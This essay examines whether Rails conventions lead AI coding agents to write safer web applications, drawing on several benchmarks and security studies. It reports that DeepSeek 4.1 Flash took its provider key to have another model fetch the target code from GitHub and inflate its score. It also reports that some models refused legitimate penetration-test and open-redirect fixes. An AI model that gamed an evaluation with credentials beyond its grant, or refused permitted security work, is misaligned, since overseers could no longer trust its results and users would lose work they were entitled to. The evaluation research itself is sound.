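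Pundit is a separate library that Rails programmers commonly add, though Ong describes it as native to the framework. The result therefore doesn't show how often agents use what Rails itself provides, but it does suggest that a well-known convention among a framework's users can outweigh an agent's habit of writing its own code. Rails made less difference where there was less agreement on a standard tool. For storing passwords and keys, Codex chose an Amazon service in half of its Rails answers, and Claude's most common answer was custom code.

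These results come from one Rails project, with about 15 answers per agent in each category. Ong counted which library the agents picked but did not measure whether the resulting rules kept anybody out. Pundit gives programmers a standard place to write an access policy and reviewers a standard place to look for it, but it doesn't supply the policy.

When asked to add role-based access control to the Next.js project, Codex defined four roles and added permission checks on the server. The project had no real login, so Codex added demonstration links to the home page for signing in under a role and offered to replace them later. It couldn't install packages or test the build because its sandbox had no access to the package registry. Claude also defined four roles, and left placeholders for the code that identifies the user. Both agents disclosed what was missing, but a manager who only tried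 the finished pages could easily mistake the access control for a complete system.

### Whether a fresh choice is better

A capable model may still choose better than a fixed template, because it can account for the particular case. If the request says that appointments belong to patients, an agent can act on that information, but the scaffold command can't. In the security study, the request said that users should see only their own records, and each of Claude's FastAPI versions failed only one of the 25 tests of stated requirements, the test for a limit on page size.

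An agent can also ask a clarifying question, which a template can't do. In the February study, only 136 of the 2,430 responses (about 6%) asked one and didn't settle on a tool. The published example is about the expected workload, not about who may read which data.

Some of the differences between projects were sensible too. Fable 5 usually chose an email service for the Next.js application, whose hosting couldn't keep a connection to a mail server open. For the Python server, which could send its own mail, the model more often wrote the few lines of code needed to do that.

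The security study found worse results for protections that the request left out. None of the 12 applications slowed down repeated login attempts, and nine accepted `a` as a password. None sent any of the three security headers that Ong and Vikati tested for, which tell a browser to refuse certain risky behaviour. A new Rails application sends two of the three by default. Automatic scanners reported no problems in any of the 12, as expected when the problems are omissions.

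Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between the FastAPI and Next.js scores to checks that FastAPI's standard components perform automatically, and the rest to the agents writing weaker code where those components were missing. They didn't test Rails, and they warn that it would probably give different results.

A fresh choice seems most justified where the right answer depends on the clinic and somebody has stated it. It seems harder to justify for decisions with the same answer nearly everywhere. Reconsidering security headers for each application brings very little benefit, and each time the model may leave them out.

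Amplifying's studies don't settle the matter because none of them directly compares the two approaches. A better test would give one model the same request for a clinic application many times. The model would choose freely in half of the runs and have to use the Rails generators and established libraries in the other half. Testers would then log in as one patient and try to open another's appointment. They would also check the routine protections, whether or not the request had mentioned them. They should report the worst runs as well as the average, since a clinic would use only one of the applications. Some months later, after a library had released a security fix, they would count how many of the applications had received it. If the freely written versions leaked fewer appointments, kept as many routine protections and were no harder to repair, there would be little reason to use the template.

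## The argument that conventions make agents more reliable

The case for pairing Rails with coding agents comes mainly from Hansson and from the membership organisation that supports Rails documentation, education and events. The Rails Foundation's *Rails is built for AI* lists the advantages and quotes Hansson and two other programmers in support. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

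1. Conventions leave the model fewer decisions. Standard names, folders and commands give it a map of the project, so it needs less prompting.
2. Programmers have published Rails code for more than twenty years, and most of it looks alike, so models have learned its patterns well.
3. Rails code is short. More of a project fits into the text a model can take in at once, and people can review the result more easily.
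4. Where Rails already supplies something, the agent will use it.
5. Agents therefore produce better software with Rails.

The Foundation expects generated changes to be closer to idiomatic Rails, but it doesn't state the fourth step outright. The argument needs that step because a protection built into Rails does little for a clinic whose agent wrote its own version instead.

Evidence that conventions help agents write better software doesn't establish that the software is safer. An application can do everything the clinic's manager asked and still show one patient's appointments to another.

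At first the support for the argument was mostly personal experience. Ivan Morgillo, one of the programmers on the Rails Foundation's page, writes that staying close to the Rails defaults makes things "100x faster", but gives no measurement. According to the Foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026), board members had a similar impression from their own teams but wanted more than anecdotes. So the Foundation commissioned a benchmark from Evil Martians, a software consultancy.

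### How the benchmark works

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported the first results in August 2026. Each of its 21 tasks is a ticket for Writebook, a publishing application from Hansson's company, 37signals. A ticket might be a bug report, a security finding or a feature request, worded as a colleague might write it. Each task depends on one Rails feature that is never named in the ticket.

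Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, describe the software that runs the tests, called lemans. A run has four steps:

1. The model gets the ticket, a short prompt and a single tool, a command line.
2. It reads and edits the application. A firewall blocks the internet, apart from the connection to the model itself.
3. When it finishes, lemans restores the test folder and a few other files, in case the agent changed them to fake a pass.
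4. Lemans runs tests that the agent has never seen. They check how the application behaves, so a hand-written replacement can pass as easily as the Rails facility.

Eight models tried each task three times, for a total of 504 runs that cost $491. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 58 of its 63 runs (92%), and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, with 65%. Every model solved six of the tasks every time. By September 2, Evil Martians had tested 17 models, and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied the top score of 92%.

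Small differences between these scores mean little. In a second *Agents on Rails* report, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) advise treating each score as 21 observations rather than 63 independent trials, with about five points of noise either way.

### Fewer decisions, and less in each file

An agent that has to change the clinic's list of appointments can work out from the naming rules where the controller and page template are. Without such rules, it would have to search for them and decide where new code belongs. The rules probably do save this work, which fits Ong's finding that agents usually picked the same access-control library in a Rails project but wrote custom code elsewhere. The benchmark can't measure how much work the rules save, though, because every run on its leaderboard used Rails.

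A common complaint about Rails is that too much happens out of sight, and this could mislead an agent as well as a person. The clinic might have this controller:

```ruby
class AppointmentsController < StaffController
  def index
    @appointments = Appointment.order(:starts_at)
  end
end
```

The login check is a filter, meaning code that runs before an action. The controller inherits it from `StaffController`, which is in another file, so the controller's own file contains no reference to a login. If an agent changed `StaffController` to `ApplicationController` while tidying up, the list could become public, and none of the deleted lines would refer to logins. An agent might also see several controllers with no visible check, assume that all of them inherit one, and add a private page to a controller that doesn't.

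Rails models have a similar problem with callbacks, code that Rails runs when it saves or deletes a record. Suppose the `Appointment` model texts the patient after each new booking. An agent that imported ten years of old appointments one at a time would send thousands of messages. It could avoid that with `insert_all`, a Rails method for adding many records at once, but then Rails would skip every callback, including one that logs who changed what.

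This objection has less force against an agent that looks beyond one file. Agents can search a project, and they can get Rails to list the filters a controller has inherited:

```
bin/rails runner 'puts AppointmentsController._process_action_callbacks.map(&:filter)'
```

Inherited filters also work as a safe default, because every page that anyone adds beneath `StaffController` starts out protected.

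In the benchmark, Kryukov and Petrov found that only a quarter of Claude Fable 5's failed runs touched the files where the fix belonged. The GPT-5.6 models found the right files in nearly 80% of their failures but fixed them incorrectly. This difference may bear on the dispute, because hidden connections could explain why Fable 5 looked in the wrong place. But a misread ticket could also explain it, and each model failed only a handful of times. A proper test would ask agents to make identical changes to two copies of one application, one with inherited filters and callbacks and one with the same behaviour written out in every file.

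The problem may be worse in older applications. Convective, a consultancy, uses agents on Rails systems that are years old and whose parts have come to depend on one another. Its *What the First Rails Agent Benchmark Tells You, and What It Can't* questions how much a score on small tasks in a clean application can predict about that work.

### Familiar code and short code

Hansson credits convention over configuration with producing more than twenty years of "great training data". But the conventions changed during those years. A model trained on public Rails code was probably trained on many applications from before 2012 that left mass assignment open, as well as newer ones with strong parameters. Even a long-established pattern may not appear in a model's output. `quote_column_name`, which makes a column name safe to insert into a database command, is nearly as old as Rails' database layer,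 but no model in the benchmark included it in its output unprompted until Fable 5.1 did in September.

Supporters of Ruby, the language used to write Rails applications, can point to a comparison by Yusuke Endoh, who helps maintain the language. According to the newsletter RoboRuby, Endoh ran Claude Code 300 times across 15 languages in March 2026, and Ruby was the fastest, cheapest and most stable, and passed every test. If Endoh divided the runs equally, each language had 20. A language with a 10% failure rate would still get through 20 runs without a failure about 12% of the time, so Ruby's perfect record doesn't rule out a failure rate that high.

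Endoh compared languages, not frameworks. The result somewhat supports the idea that models write Ruby well and cheaply. If agents do well with Rails, part of the reason may therefore be Ruby, which makes it harder to credit Rails conventions.

A model can also write a language well and still not choose it. RoboRuby describes another test, Chad Fowler's whichlang, which gives agents coding tasks without naming a language. Across 210 builds, the agents never chose Ruby. The clinic's manager would probably have to ask for Rails by name to benefit from its conventions.

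The argument that shorter code helps agents depends on how much text a model can handle at once. According to SerpApi's *why is ruby on rails a great fit for ai agents*, an agent loses much of the earlier detail when its harness condenses a long session. Shorter code should delay that condensing. SerpApi concedes that critics have a point when they call Rails a large framework with many generated files. For example, the clinic's one-line scaffold command created seventeen files.

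The choice of model seems to affect cost far more than code length could. On the same Writebook tickets, Opus 5 cost 132 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna. Even Luna used 140,000 to 236,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each of three runs of a small task that Dementyev and colleagues give as an example. Much of that was presumably earlier conversation, resent in every round.

Hansson also argues that people can review short code quickly and confidently. If programmers no longer type code by hand, review is most of their remaining work. According to Coelho's *Be Q, Not James Bond*, Hansson told the Rails World conference that typing code manually at 37signals is now an exception that needs justification.

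The benchmark doesn't test this claim, because automated tests, not human reviewers, grade the code. Less boilerplate must leave a reviewer with less to read, but the amount of code also depends on the model. Opus 5's changes were 1.65 times as long as the typical change for the same task. It's less clear that a reviewer would catch more mistakes. `Appointment.find(params[:id])` is short and familiar to Rails programmers, so a reviewer may read straight past it.

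### How often agents use what Rails supplies

Kryukov and Petrov measured "Rails API recall", or how often a model used the Rails feature that a task was built around. In the first report, recall ranged from 8% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 35% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 later raised the maximum to 41%.

These figures look terrible for the idea that agents will use what the framework supplies, and they agree with Amplifying's finding that agents often write custom code. But they count only the runs in which the model thought of the facility unprompted. A fuller breakdown in the September *Agents on Rails* report (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gives the number of runs of each kind:

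| Model | Recalled it unprompted | Found it while working | Saw it but passed it over | Wrote its own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26 | 9 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21 | 6 | 21 | 12 |

Fable 5 also produced no change in three runs. If the models used the facility whenever they recalled or found it, as the categories seem to imply, Fable 5.1 used it in 35 of 63 runs, or 56%. That is much better than 41%, but still low for tasks that Evil Martians built around something Rails supplies.

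In 20 of the 28 runs where Fable 5.1 delivered something other than the facility, the facility had already come up during the work, so ignorance of it doesn't explain most of these runs.

Code can sometimes be safe without using a built-in Rails feature. If the clinic lets receptionists choose which column to sort appointments by, an agent could prevent SQL injection without `quote_column_name` by accepting only column names on a short list.

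### Whether using it improves the result

When the model recalled the facility, its runs passed 92% of the time, compared with 87% for hand-written solutions. Runs where it came across the facility but delivered something else passed 64% of the time. Kryukov and Petrov conclude that the facility is worth using.

The gaps could come entirely from differences between the tasks. Suppose runs on an easy ticket pass 95% of the time, runs on a hard one pass 60%, and using the Rails facility makes no difference to either. The facility for the easy ticket is well known, so models use it in 40 runs out of 100. For the hard ticket, they use it in 5 out of 100. The runs that used a facility would then pass 41 times out of 45 (91%), and the others 114 out of 155 (74%).

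Something similar may explain the 64%. A model searches longer on a hard ticket, which makes it more likely to find the facility. Differences between models could add to the effect, since Fable 5 had both a higher score and a higher recall rate than DeepSeek. Evil Martians has published the raw runs, so comparing runs of the same model on the same task could remove much of the problem.

An experiment with Luna comes closer to testing cause and effect. Kryukov and Petrov gave it the Rails guides, reference documentation and pointers to the right places. Luna used the Rails facilities more often and wrote fewer replacements for them, but its success rate barely changed. When they instead left out the documentation and let Luna reason for longer, its score rose from 73% to about 86%, and then to 89% at a higher reasoning setting.

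Luna is only one model, but other comparisons give similar results. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled the right facility in 25.4% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 15.9%, yet Sonnet 5 solved six fewer runs and took twice as long. Dementyev and colleagues conclude that "Better recall doesn't buy the result". That seems right for whether the code works when the agent finishes. But the benchmark doesn't measure what happens to the code afterwards, when a fix in Rails would reach applications that use the facility but not those that use a replacement.

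### Feature tickets and whole applications

The small tasks were soon too easy to separate the best models, so Evil Martians added a second stage of 20 feature tickets for Fizzy, another 37signals application. In September, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, reported scores at each model's default reasoning effort and at the highest setting. Several of the models had also done the small tasks:

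| Model | Small tasks, default effort | Feature tickets, default effort | Feature tickets, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 35% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83% | 15% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 13% | 13% |

Kimi K3, whose default setting is already its highest, solved nine in ten of the small tasks but about one in eight of the feature tickets. Both applications follow Rails conventions, so conventions alone can't make an agent reliable on work the size of these tickets. They may still help, since nobody knows how the same models would have done on the same features in another framework.

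The second stage also showed how hard it is to run a fair test. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash first scored 37% at its highest setting, which would have put it second. When Evil Martians read the transcripts, they found that in 22 of its 60 runs, the model had taken the key that connected it to its provider and used it to ask another model with web search to find Fizzy's code on GitHub. Those runs produced 14 of its 22 passes. After Evil Martians put the key out of reach and cut off the network, the model scored 17%.

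While investigating, Kryukov and colleagues also found a mistake in their grading. Lemans had been restoring the application's old tests before grading each run. A new feature can require changes to those tests, so some runs with a finished feature had scored zero. They regraded every run in the stage.

In October, Evil Martians released a third stage that is closer to what the clinic's manager would ask for. Dementyev and Turner (2026) explain in *The Agents on Rails Files* that each task is now a story in several steps. Each step is a new session, and the agent must work with whatever it left behind in the last one. Some tasks start from nothing and ask for a full application, described only in product terms.

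The graders can't write ordinary Rails tests for an application they have never seen, because two good answers may have different pages and buttons. They test it from outside, through a web browser or by sending requests. The scoring is also finer, because a run that passes every required check earns extra credit for optional ones, while a run that fails any required check gets zero.

All three stages share some limits. The Foundation exists partly to promote Rails, and Evil Martians sells Rails work and runs a Ruby conference. Both have published results unfavourable to Rails, along with the runs behind them, so their interest is a weak reason to doubt the scores. It is a stronger reason to question what they chose to compare. The leaderboard ranks models on Rails and includes no rival framework, so it is useful for choosing a model but not for deciding whether to use Rails.

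Dementyev and Turner also ran the same tests on applications written in Rust, but Rust is a different language with its own libraries, so any gap in the results would combine the effects of language and conventions. A fairer test would compare Rails with a Ruby framework that has few conventions, using the same models and product descriptions.

The choice of applications also limits how far the results generalize. Medeiros (2026), in *Run the Rails Agent Benchmark Yourself*, points out that the Writebook scores don't describe anyone else's application, and encourages teams to test their own with lemans. Writebook and Fizzy are probably a favourable case, since the person who invented the conventions runs the company that wrote them.

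### From working software to safe software

Some of the small tasks do involve security. One gives the agent the findings of a penetration test, in which specialists attack an application to find its weaknesses. Fable 5 refused the task on all three attempts, apparently because of the wording, while Fable 5.1 fixed every finding. Gemini 3.7 Flash refused a ticket about an open redirect, a flaw that lets an attacker use a trusted site's address to send visitors somewhere else.

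In these tasks, somebody has already found and described the flaw. The clinic's missing ownership check goes unreported until a patient sees another patient's appointment. An agent could be excellent at repairing reported flaws and still leave out protections that nobody asked for.

Two of the hardest small tasks are closer to the clinic's problem. In one, the agent must erase a user's account, in the spirit of European privacy law, but the scope of the job isn't clearly defined. Only 8 of 24 runs passed in the first report. The other is a bug in deleting embedded images, where the visible fault hides a second one. Kryukov and Petrov call it the hardest task of all. Both require the agent to notice something that isn't stated in the ticket, as it would have to with an access policy. Two tasks can't establish a general weakness, but they are a reason not to treat a 92% average as a safety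 score.

To find out whether Rails makes an agent's software safer, testers would have to attack the finished applications, as the benchmark BaxBench does, and make the same attacks on applications built with other frameworks.

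## Whether the framework changes the security of generated code

BaxBench attacks finished applications, and Rails is one of the frameworks it covers. If a framework's protections carry over to code that a model writes, the same application should be safer in Rails than in a framework that leaves more of those protections to the programmer.

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, a project led from ETH Zurich, wrote 28 scenarios. Each describes a small backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. One is a forum, another a recipe site, another a service that stores users' secrets. A model has to build every scenario in 14 frameworks, which include Rails, Django and Flask (both for Python) and Express (for JavaScript). That makes 392 tasks, and each goes like this:

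1. The model gets a description of the application and a formal list of its web addresses, with the input each one takes and the answer it should give.
2. Testers start the finished application in an isolated container and run functional tests, which send ordinary requests and check the replies.
3. They then run exploits, which are real attacks. One might try SQL injection, or ask for a file outside the folder that the application is supposed to serve. Another might look in the database for passwords stored as plain text.

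The tests depend on the addresses, not the code behind them, so the same exploit can be run against the Rails and Flask versions. A successful exploit proves that an application is vulnerable, but other attacks may work where the tested one fails, so the scores may overstate the applications' security.

Vero and colleagues use two measures. The share correct is the proportion of applications that pass every functional test. The share correct and secure is the proportion that pass every functional test and also withstand every exploit. Suppose a model builds all 28 scenarios in two frameworks:

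| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications built | 28 | 28 |
| Correct | 14 (50%) | 21 (75%) |
| Correct and secure | 7 (25%) | 9 (32%) |
| Secure among the correct | 7 of 14 (50%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |

Framework B scores higher on "correct and secure" only because more of its applications work. Framework A does better in the last row, which is the relevant one if the clinic's manager already has a working site and wants to know whether somebody can break into it.

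### Protection, practice and extra files

The scores from the original paper are now out of date. The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o1, produced functionally correct programs for about 60% of the tasks, and exploits succeeded against about half of the models' correct programs. The comparison between frameworks is still useful because later work has mostly left out Rails.

Vero and colleagues found that models struggled more to write correct and secure applications in less popular frameworks. This seems to count against the idea that built-in protection decides the outcome, but a low score can have several causes. A model that has seen little code for a framework will probably do worse at everything. A framework that spreads an application over several files, as Rails does, gives the model more chances to get a name or a connection wrong, which should mostly reduce correctness. Built-in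 protection should have a narrower effect, reducing only the weaknesses it covers.

So the rates for individual weaknesses are more informative than the totals. When the prompt didn't mention security, these were the rates of cross-site scripting:

| Framework | Applications with the weakness |
|---|---|
| Rails | 44% |
| Express | 95% |
| Django | 96% |
| Flask | 99% |

Rails is far ahead, though 44% is still a poor result for a problem that its developers largely solved for human programmers in 2010.

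Django's 96% is the more surprising figure. Like Rails, Django escapes values in its page templates by default and spreads an ordinary application over several files. Models are also familiar with Python. If having the default were enough, Django's figure should have been close to that of Rails.

The likely reason is that a default protects only the code that passes through it. Many of these small applications need just one scrap of HTML, and a model can build that as a string without touching a page template. The two frameworks then behave differently:

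```
return HttpResponse(f"<h1>{title}</h1>")    # Django
render html: "<h1>#{title}</h1>"            # Rails
```

Django sends the string as it is, so the heading displays properly. But any script that somebody typed as the title is sent too, which leaves the page open to attack. Rails escapes the whole string because nothing marks it as trusted. This is safe, but the heading tags show up as text on the page until the programmer adds `html_safe`. This difference may explain a good part of the gap, though the rates alone can't confirm that the models wrote code like this.

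A difference this large can't easily be explained by which applications worked well enough to be attacked. Weak models may fail to get a Rails application working at all, so the working ones may come disproportionately from strong models. But if 99% of the Flask applications had the hole, the strong models must have left it in nearly all of theirs too. Those models would have to be writing safer code in Rails specifically, which is what we would expect if safe defaults help.

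The figures for password storage are harder to interpret. The rate of badly protected credentials was zero in Rails and 31% in Django. Both frameworks can hash passwords for the programmer. Rails does so with one line in the model class, `has_secure_password`, which almost every tutorial on Rails logins includes. Django's built-in user accounts also hash passwords, but if a language model defines its own user table with an ordinary text column for the password, Django doesn't hash it automatically. The zero could reflect a convention that language models have learned well. It could also arise because few of the working Rails applications stored passwords at all. Most of the Django applications didn't have the weakness either, so which Rails applications happened to work could make a real difference to the rate.

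### Weaknesses that a default could have prevented

BaxBench tests for 13 kinds of weakness, and a framework can do much more about some than about others:

| Weakness | Does BaxBench test for it? | What a framework default can do |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes | Prevent it, as long as the code uses the framework's query methods |
| Cross-site scripting | Yes | Prevent it, as long as the page goes through the framework's escaping |
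| Badly stored passwords | Yes | Prevent it only if the code uses the framework's password feature |
| One user reading another's data | Yes | Demand a login, but not decide who owns what |
| Cross-site request forgery | No | Prevent it in an application with browser sessions |
| Mass assignment | Not as a category of its own | Refuse to save fields that nobody has listed |

The CSRF token and strong parameters, two of the protections Rails developers argued about longest, therefore add little or nothing to Rails's score on this test.

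Vero and colleagues narrowed the comparison further by creating the Rails project with `rails new . --api`, which makes an API-only application. That is a sensible choice for most of the scenarios, which call for a programming interface without browser pages, but it leaves out page templates and the forgery check. A few scenarios must still return HTML, because a cross-site scripting exploit needs it, but the model has to produce that HTML without the usual Rails page templates. The clinic's site, with its forms and logged-in receptionists, would rely on both the templates and the forgery check.

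BaxBench may therefore underestimate the security of Rails as the clinic would use it. In one respect it may also overestimate it, because a model that writes each controller from a description never runs the scaffold command, so it doesn't start from a template that lets any visitor open any record.

Later results suggest that a framework's default protection against SQL injection matters less than it used to. In *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran a new set of exploits against the original scenarios. Among 122 working versions of the recipe site, 96% resisted SQL injection but only 38% resisted cross-site scripting. Among 128 working versions of the service that stores secrets, 98% resisted SQL injection but only 69% passed the access control test. These figures pool many models and frameworks. Models seem to have learned to prevent SQL injection whichever framework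 they use, so a framework that also prevents it adds little. No framework provides a default rule for who may read whose secrets.

### Newer models and harder tests

AutoBaxBuilder, the system behind those figures, uses language models to write new scenarios along with their tests and exploits. It accepts an exploit only if the exploit can tell a vulnerable application from a patched copy of the same application. Von Arx and colleagues used it to build AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new scenarios that average nearly three addresses each, against about two in BaxBench. The strongest model they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did as follows:

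| Scenarios | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure among the correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| AutoBaxBench, all | 83% | 36% | 43% |
| AutoBaxBench, hardest ten | 83% | 25% | 30% |

The model wrote working software about as often in all three rows, but less of it was secure. Part of the drop comes from stricter testing. On the original 28 scenarios, replacing the human experts' exploits with AutoBaxBuilder's lowered the share of code that was both correct and secure from 60% to 44%.

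Von Arx and colleagues also found mistakes in the original tests. One scenario requires an animated image with a set duration for each frame. The test read the duration in milliseconds as if it were seconds, so nearly every application failed, and the few that passed had set the duration wrongly. An error like this lowers the scores of every framework, so it matters more for judging models than for comparing Rails with Flask.

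Giving the model tools didn't reliably help. GPT-5 got 74% of the BaxBench tasks correct when working inside Codex, compared with 57% when it answered in one go, and the share of its solutions that were both correct and secure rose from 52% to 59%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was about as correct inside Claude Code as in a single answer, but its share of correct and secure solutions fell from 70% to 54%. The prompts differed, as the single-answer prompts included a reminder to follow good security practice, while the agents were told to test their own work for correctness and security. For both models, a smaller proportion of working applications withstood the exploits when an agent had written them.

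Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more than a year old. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., November 2026) reports tests of agents running GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios. For all three, adding one general sentence asking for good security practice substantially raised the share of results that were both correct and secure. The agents can evidently write protections that they leave out when not asked for them. The tests used Flask, Express, a Go library and a Rust framework, so they don't show how Rails or Django compares with other frameworks.

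The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) is a harder test, with 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, ranging from filling in a single function to rebuilding a whole source tree. The best of six leading agents produced code that was both functional and secure on only 25% of them. The tasks differ too much from BaxBench's for this to show a decline, but it does show that newer models still often fail to produce working, secure code.

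### How large a framework effect would have to be

One small comparison between frameworks appears in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), where an agent built the 28 BaxBench scenarios in both FastAPI and Flask. FastAPI automatically checks incoming data, a feature Ong and Vikati credited in their study, while Flask leaves most of these checks to the programmer. When the agent received no security reminder, 16 of the 23 correct FastAPI applications (70%) and 18 of the 24 correct Flask applications (75%) withstood every exploit.

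That looks like no effect, but with so few applications the true difference could be about 20 points in FastAPI's favour or 30 in Flask's. The exploits may also have little to do with FastAPI's checks, which catch a badly formed date but not a well-formed request for somebody else's record.

Other changes moved the scores by a similar amount without changing the framework. When the model wrote FastAPI applications in a single response, 65% of the correct ones were secure. This rose to 85% with a reminder written to match the exploits. A real customer wouldn't know which attacks to expect, but the result indicates how much the wording of a request can matter. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divided the work among a planner, a security adviser, a coder and a reviewer, all played by the same model. On BaxBench, this raised the share of applications that were both correct and secure by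 about 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11 for its smaller version.

A framework comparison has to hold all of this constant, and even then it compares whole frameworks rather than individual defaults. Switching from Flask to Rails changes the language, the number of files, the amount of training data and dozens of defaults at once. The cross-site scripting figures are the best evidence that a default affects security, because they concern one weakness, there is a plausible mechanism, and other explanations fit the figures badly.

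Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on whether agents copy vulnerabilities from nearby code. They kept the task, model and framework the same and changed only the neighbouring applications. Researchers could test a Rails default the same way by giving a model two copies of Rails, identical except that one no longer escapes strings, and attacking the applications it builds with each.

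### Strict rules in the browser

A model can easily bypass Django's defaults, but not Chrome's rules for extensions, the small programs that add features to the browser. Chrome runs the parts of an extension separately. A content script can read and change the web page the user is viewing, but it can't access the browser's cookies or history. A background script can access them if the extension has permission. The two scripts can communicate only by sending messages through channels that Chrome provides, and Chrome enforces this separation whatever the code contains.

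*When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write secure extensions under these rules. The researchers took 140 real extensions that earlier researchers had found to be vulnerable and described each one's purpose in plain words. Nine models then wrote each extension up to 12 times, with a general instruction to make it work "correctly and securely". A program called CoCo traced how data could flow through the finished code and flagged dangerous routes, such as one from an outside message to the user's cookies. The researchers checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and found no false alarms and two missed flaws.

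The reported vulnerability rates range from about 19% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 50% for Llama 3.1 405B, measured as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt was vulnerable. The share of individual attempts that were vulnerable is between about 6% and 17%, depending on the model. This second measure is closer to the risk for someone who generates a single extension, but if many people generate the same type of extension, some of them will get a vulnerable one.

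The rates for particular purposes also need careful interpretation because they can rest on very few scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 83% for extensions that handle logins, for example, means five scenarios out of six. Liu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models may do worse, but of the three they tested, one had the lowest rate of all nine models and another roughly matched GPT-4o.

The most common flaw was giving private browser data to code that shouldn't have it. Adapted to the clinic, one of the patterns looks like this:

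```javascript
chrome.runtime.onMessageExternal.addListener((message, sender, reply) => {
  chrome.cookies.get({ url: "https://clinic.example", name: "login" }, reply);
  return true;
});
```

The extension listens for messages from outside and answers each one with the cookie that keeps the receptionist logged in. Anyone who has that cookie can probably use the clinic's system as the receptionist. Chrome supplies the sender's identity in `sender`, but the code never checks it. The exchange follows the rules because the message arrives through the proper channel and the background script has permission to read cookies. Chrome cannot detect that this particular cookie should be kept private.

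By default, a web page can't send the extension such a message unless the extension's settings file names that page, but other extensions can send one unless the file restricts them. A developer who forgets about the settings is therefore protected against hostile pages but not against hostile extensions.

In one scenario, spelling out requirements such as checking where a message came from led the model to use a different listener, which accepts messages only from within the extension. Every run had included a general request for security, but that hadn't been enough to prevent the flaw. But when Liu and colleagues described in more detail how the original extensions had implemented their features, the share of vulnerable scenarios rose for most models, in some cases to 60% or more. The originals were insecure, so a closer description may have led the models to reproduce the same flaws.

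Liu and colleagues chose purposes for which human developers had already written vulnerable extensions, so the rates don't describe extensions in general. They didn't test whether the generated extensions worked or try to exploit the flaws, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Their findings show that strict rules alone don't make generated code safe. They don't show whether the rules helped, because CoCo counts only the flaws that remain. If a model writes a content script that tries to read the browser's cookies directly, Chrome blocks it, and CoCo doesn't count the attempt as a prevented flaw. Counting prevented flaws would require giving the same 140 descriptions to the same models on a platform that lets every script read everything.

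## Existing code as the convention an agent copies

The Chrome experiment suggests that a model can pick up a flaw from a close description of older software. A coding agent can usually read the older software itself. If the clinic's manager asks for a prescriptions page, the agent will probably open `AppointmentsController` to see how the application does things, then write similar code.

A local convention is a pattern that an agent infers from code already in the repository and repeats as if it were a rule. Like a Rails convention, it settles a question without anyone having to raise it. But the Rails maintainers chose their conventions, documented them and argued about them in public, and they could correct the mass assignment default for every new application. A local convention starts when a person or an agent first solves a problem, perhaps in a hurry. Nobody designed or vetted that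 solution as a rule, and it can be wrong. The code usually doesn't show whether a missing check was deliberate.

A framework's template can also become a local convention. The scaffold writes `Appointment.find(params[:id])` as a starting point for the programmer to change. If nobody changes it, the next agent to read the repository takes it as the way this application looks up records.

Companies that make agents encourage this copying. Anthropic's *Prompt library* recommends asking Claude to study one feature and build another the same way, explaining that Claude follows the codebase's conventions when it has an example and general best practices otherwise. The system prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells the model to follow existing patterns and explain any departure. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says to reuse existing code as long as that preserves correctness. The advice is reasonable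 because consistent code is easier to maintain and reuse avoids hand-written replacements, but it works badly when general best practice would have been safer than the example.

Programmers copy bad examples too. In *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) had 29 developers extend small systems, half of which the researchers had filled with poor code. Developers working in the poor systems were more likely to choose unhelpful names and to rewrite functions they could have reused.

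Early code models had a related weakness. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that one potential bug in the surrounding code more than halved a model's pass rate. The best evidence on current agents is the November 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, who changed the security of existing code while keeping the task the same.

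### A new application among old ones

In the first experiment, an agent builds a small backend application in a project that may already contain others. There are 96 tasks, made from 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios in four frameworks. The other applications sit in neighbouring folders, and the new one doesn't need them for anything. Each task has three versions:

- no neighbours, so the agent starts with nothing to copy
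- up to five insecure neighbours, each with at least one type of weakness that could also occur in the new application
- up to five secure neighbours, which are the same applications with those weaknesses fixed

Sun and colleagues made the secure and insecure versions by adding or removing small security patches, then confirmed that the applications still worked. An agent therefore can't rely on failing tests to recognise insecure neighbouring code.

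As in BaxBench, the score is the share of runs that are correct and secure, meaning that they pass every test and withstand every exploit. Any runs that ran out of time count towards the total. Each model had 288 runs per version, with three attempts at each task. The table shows the change in this share, in percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. Sol's loss and Opus 5's gain are calculated from the published averages.

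| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
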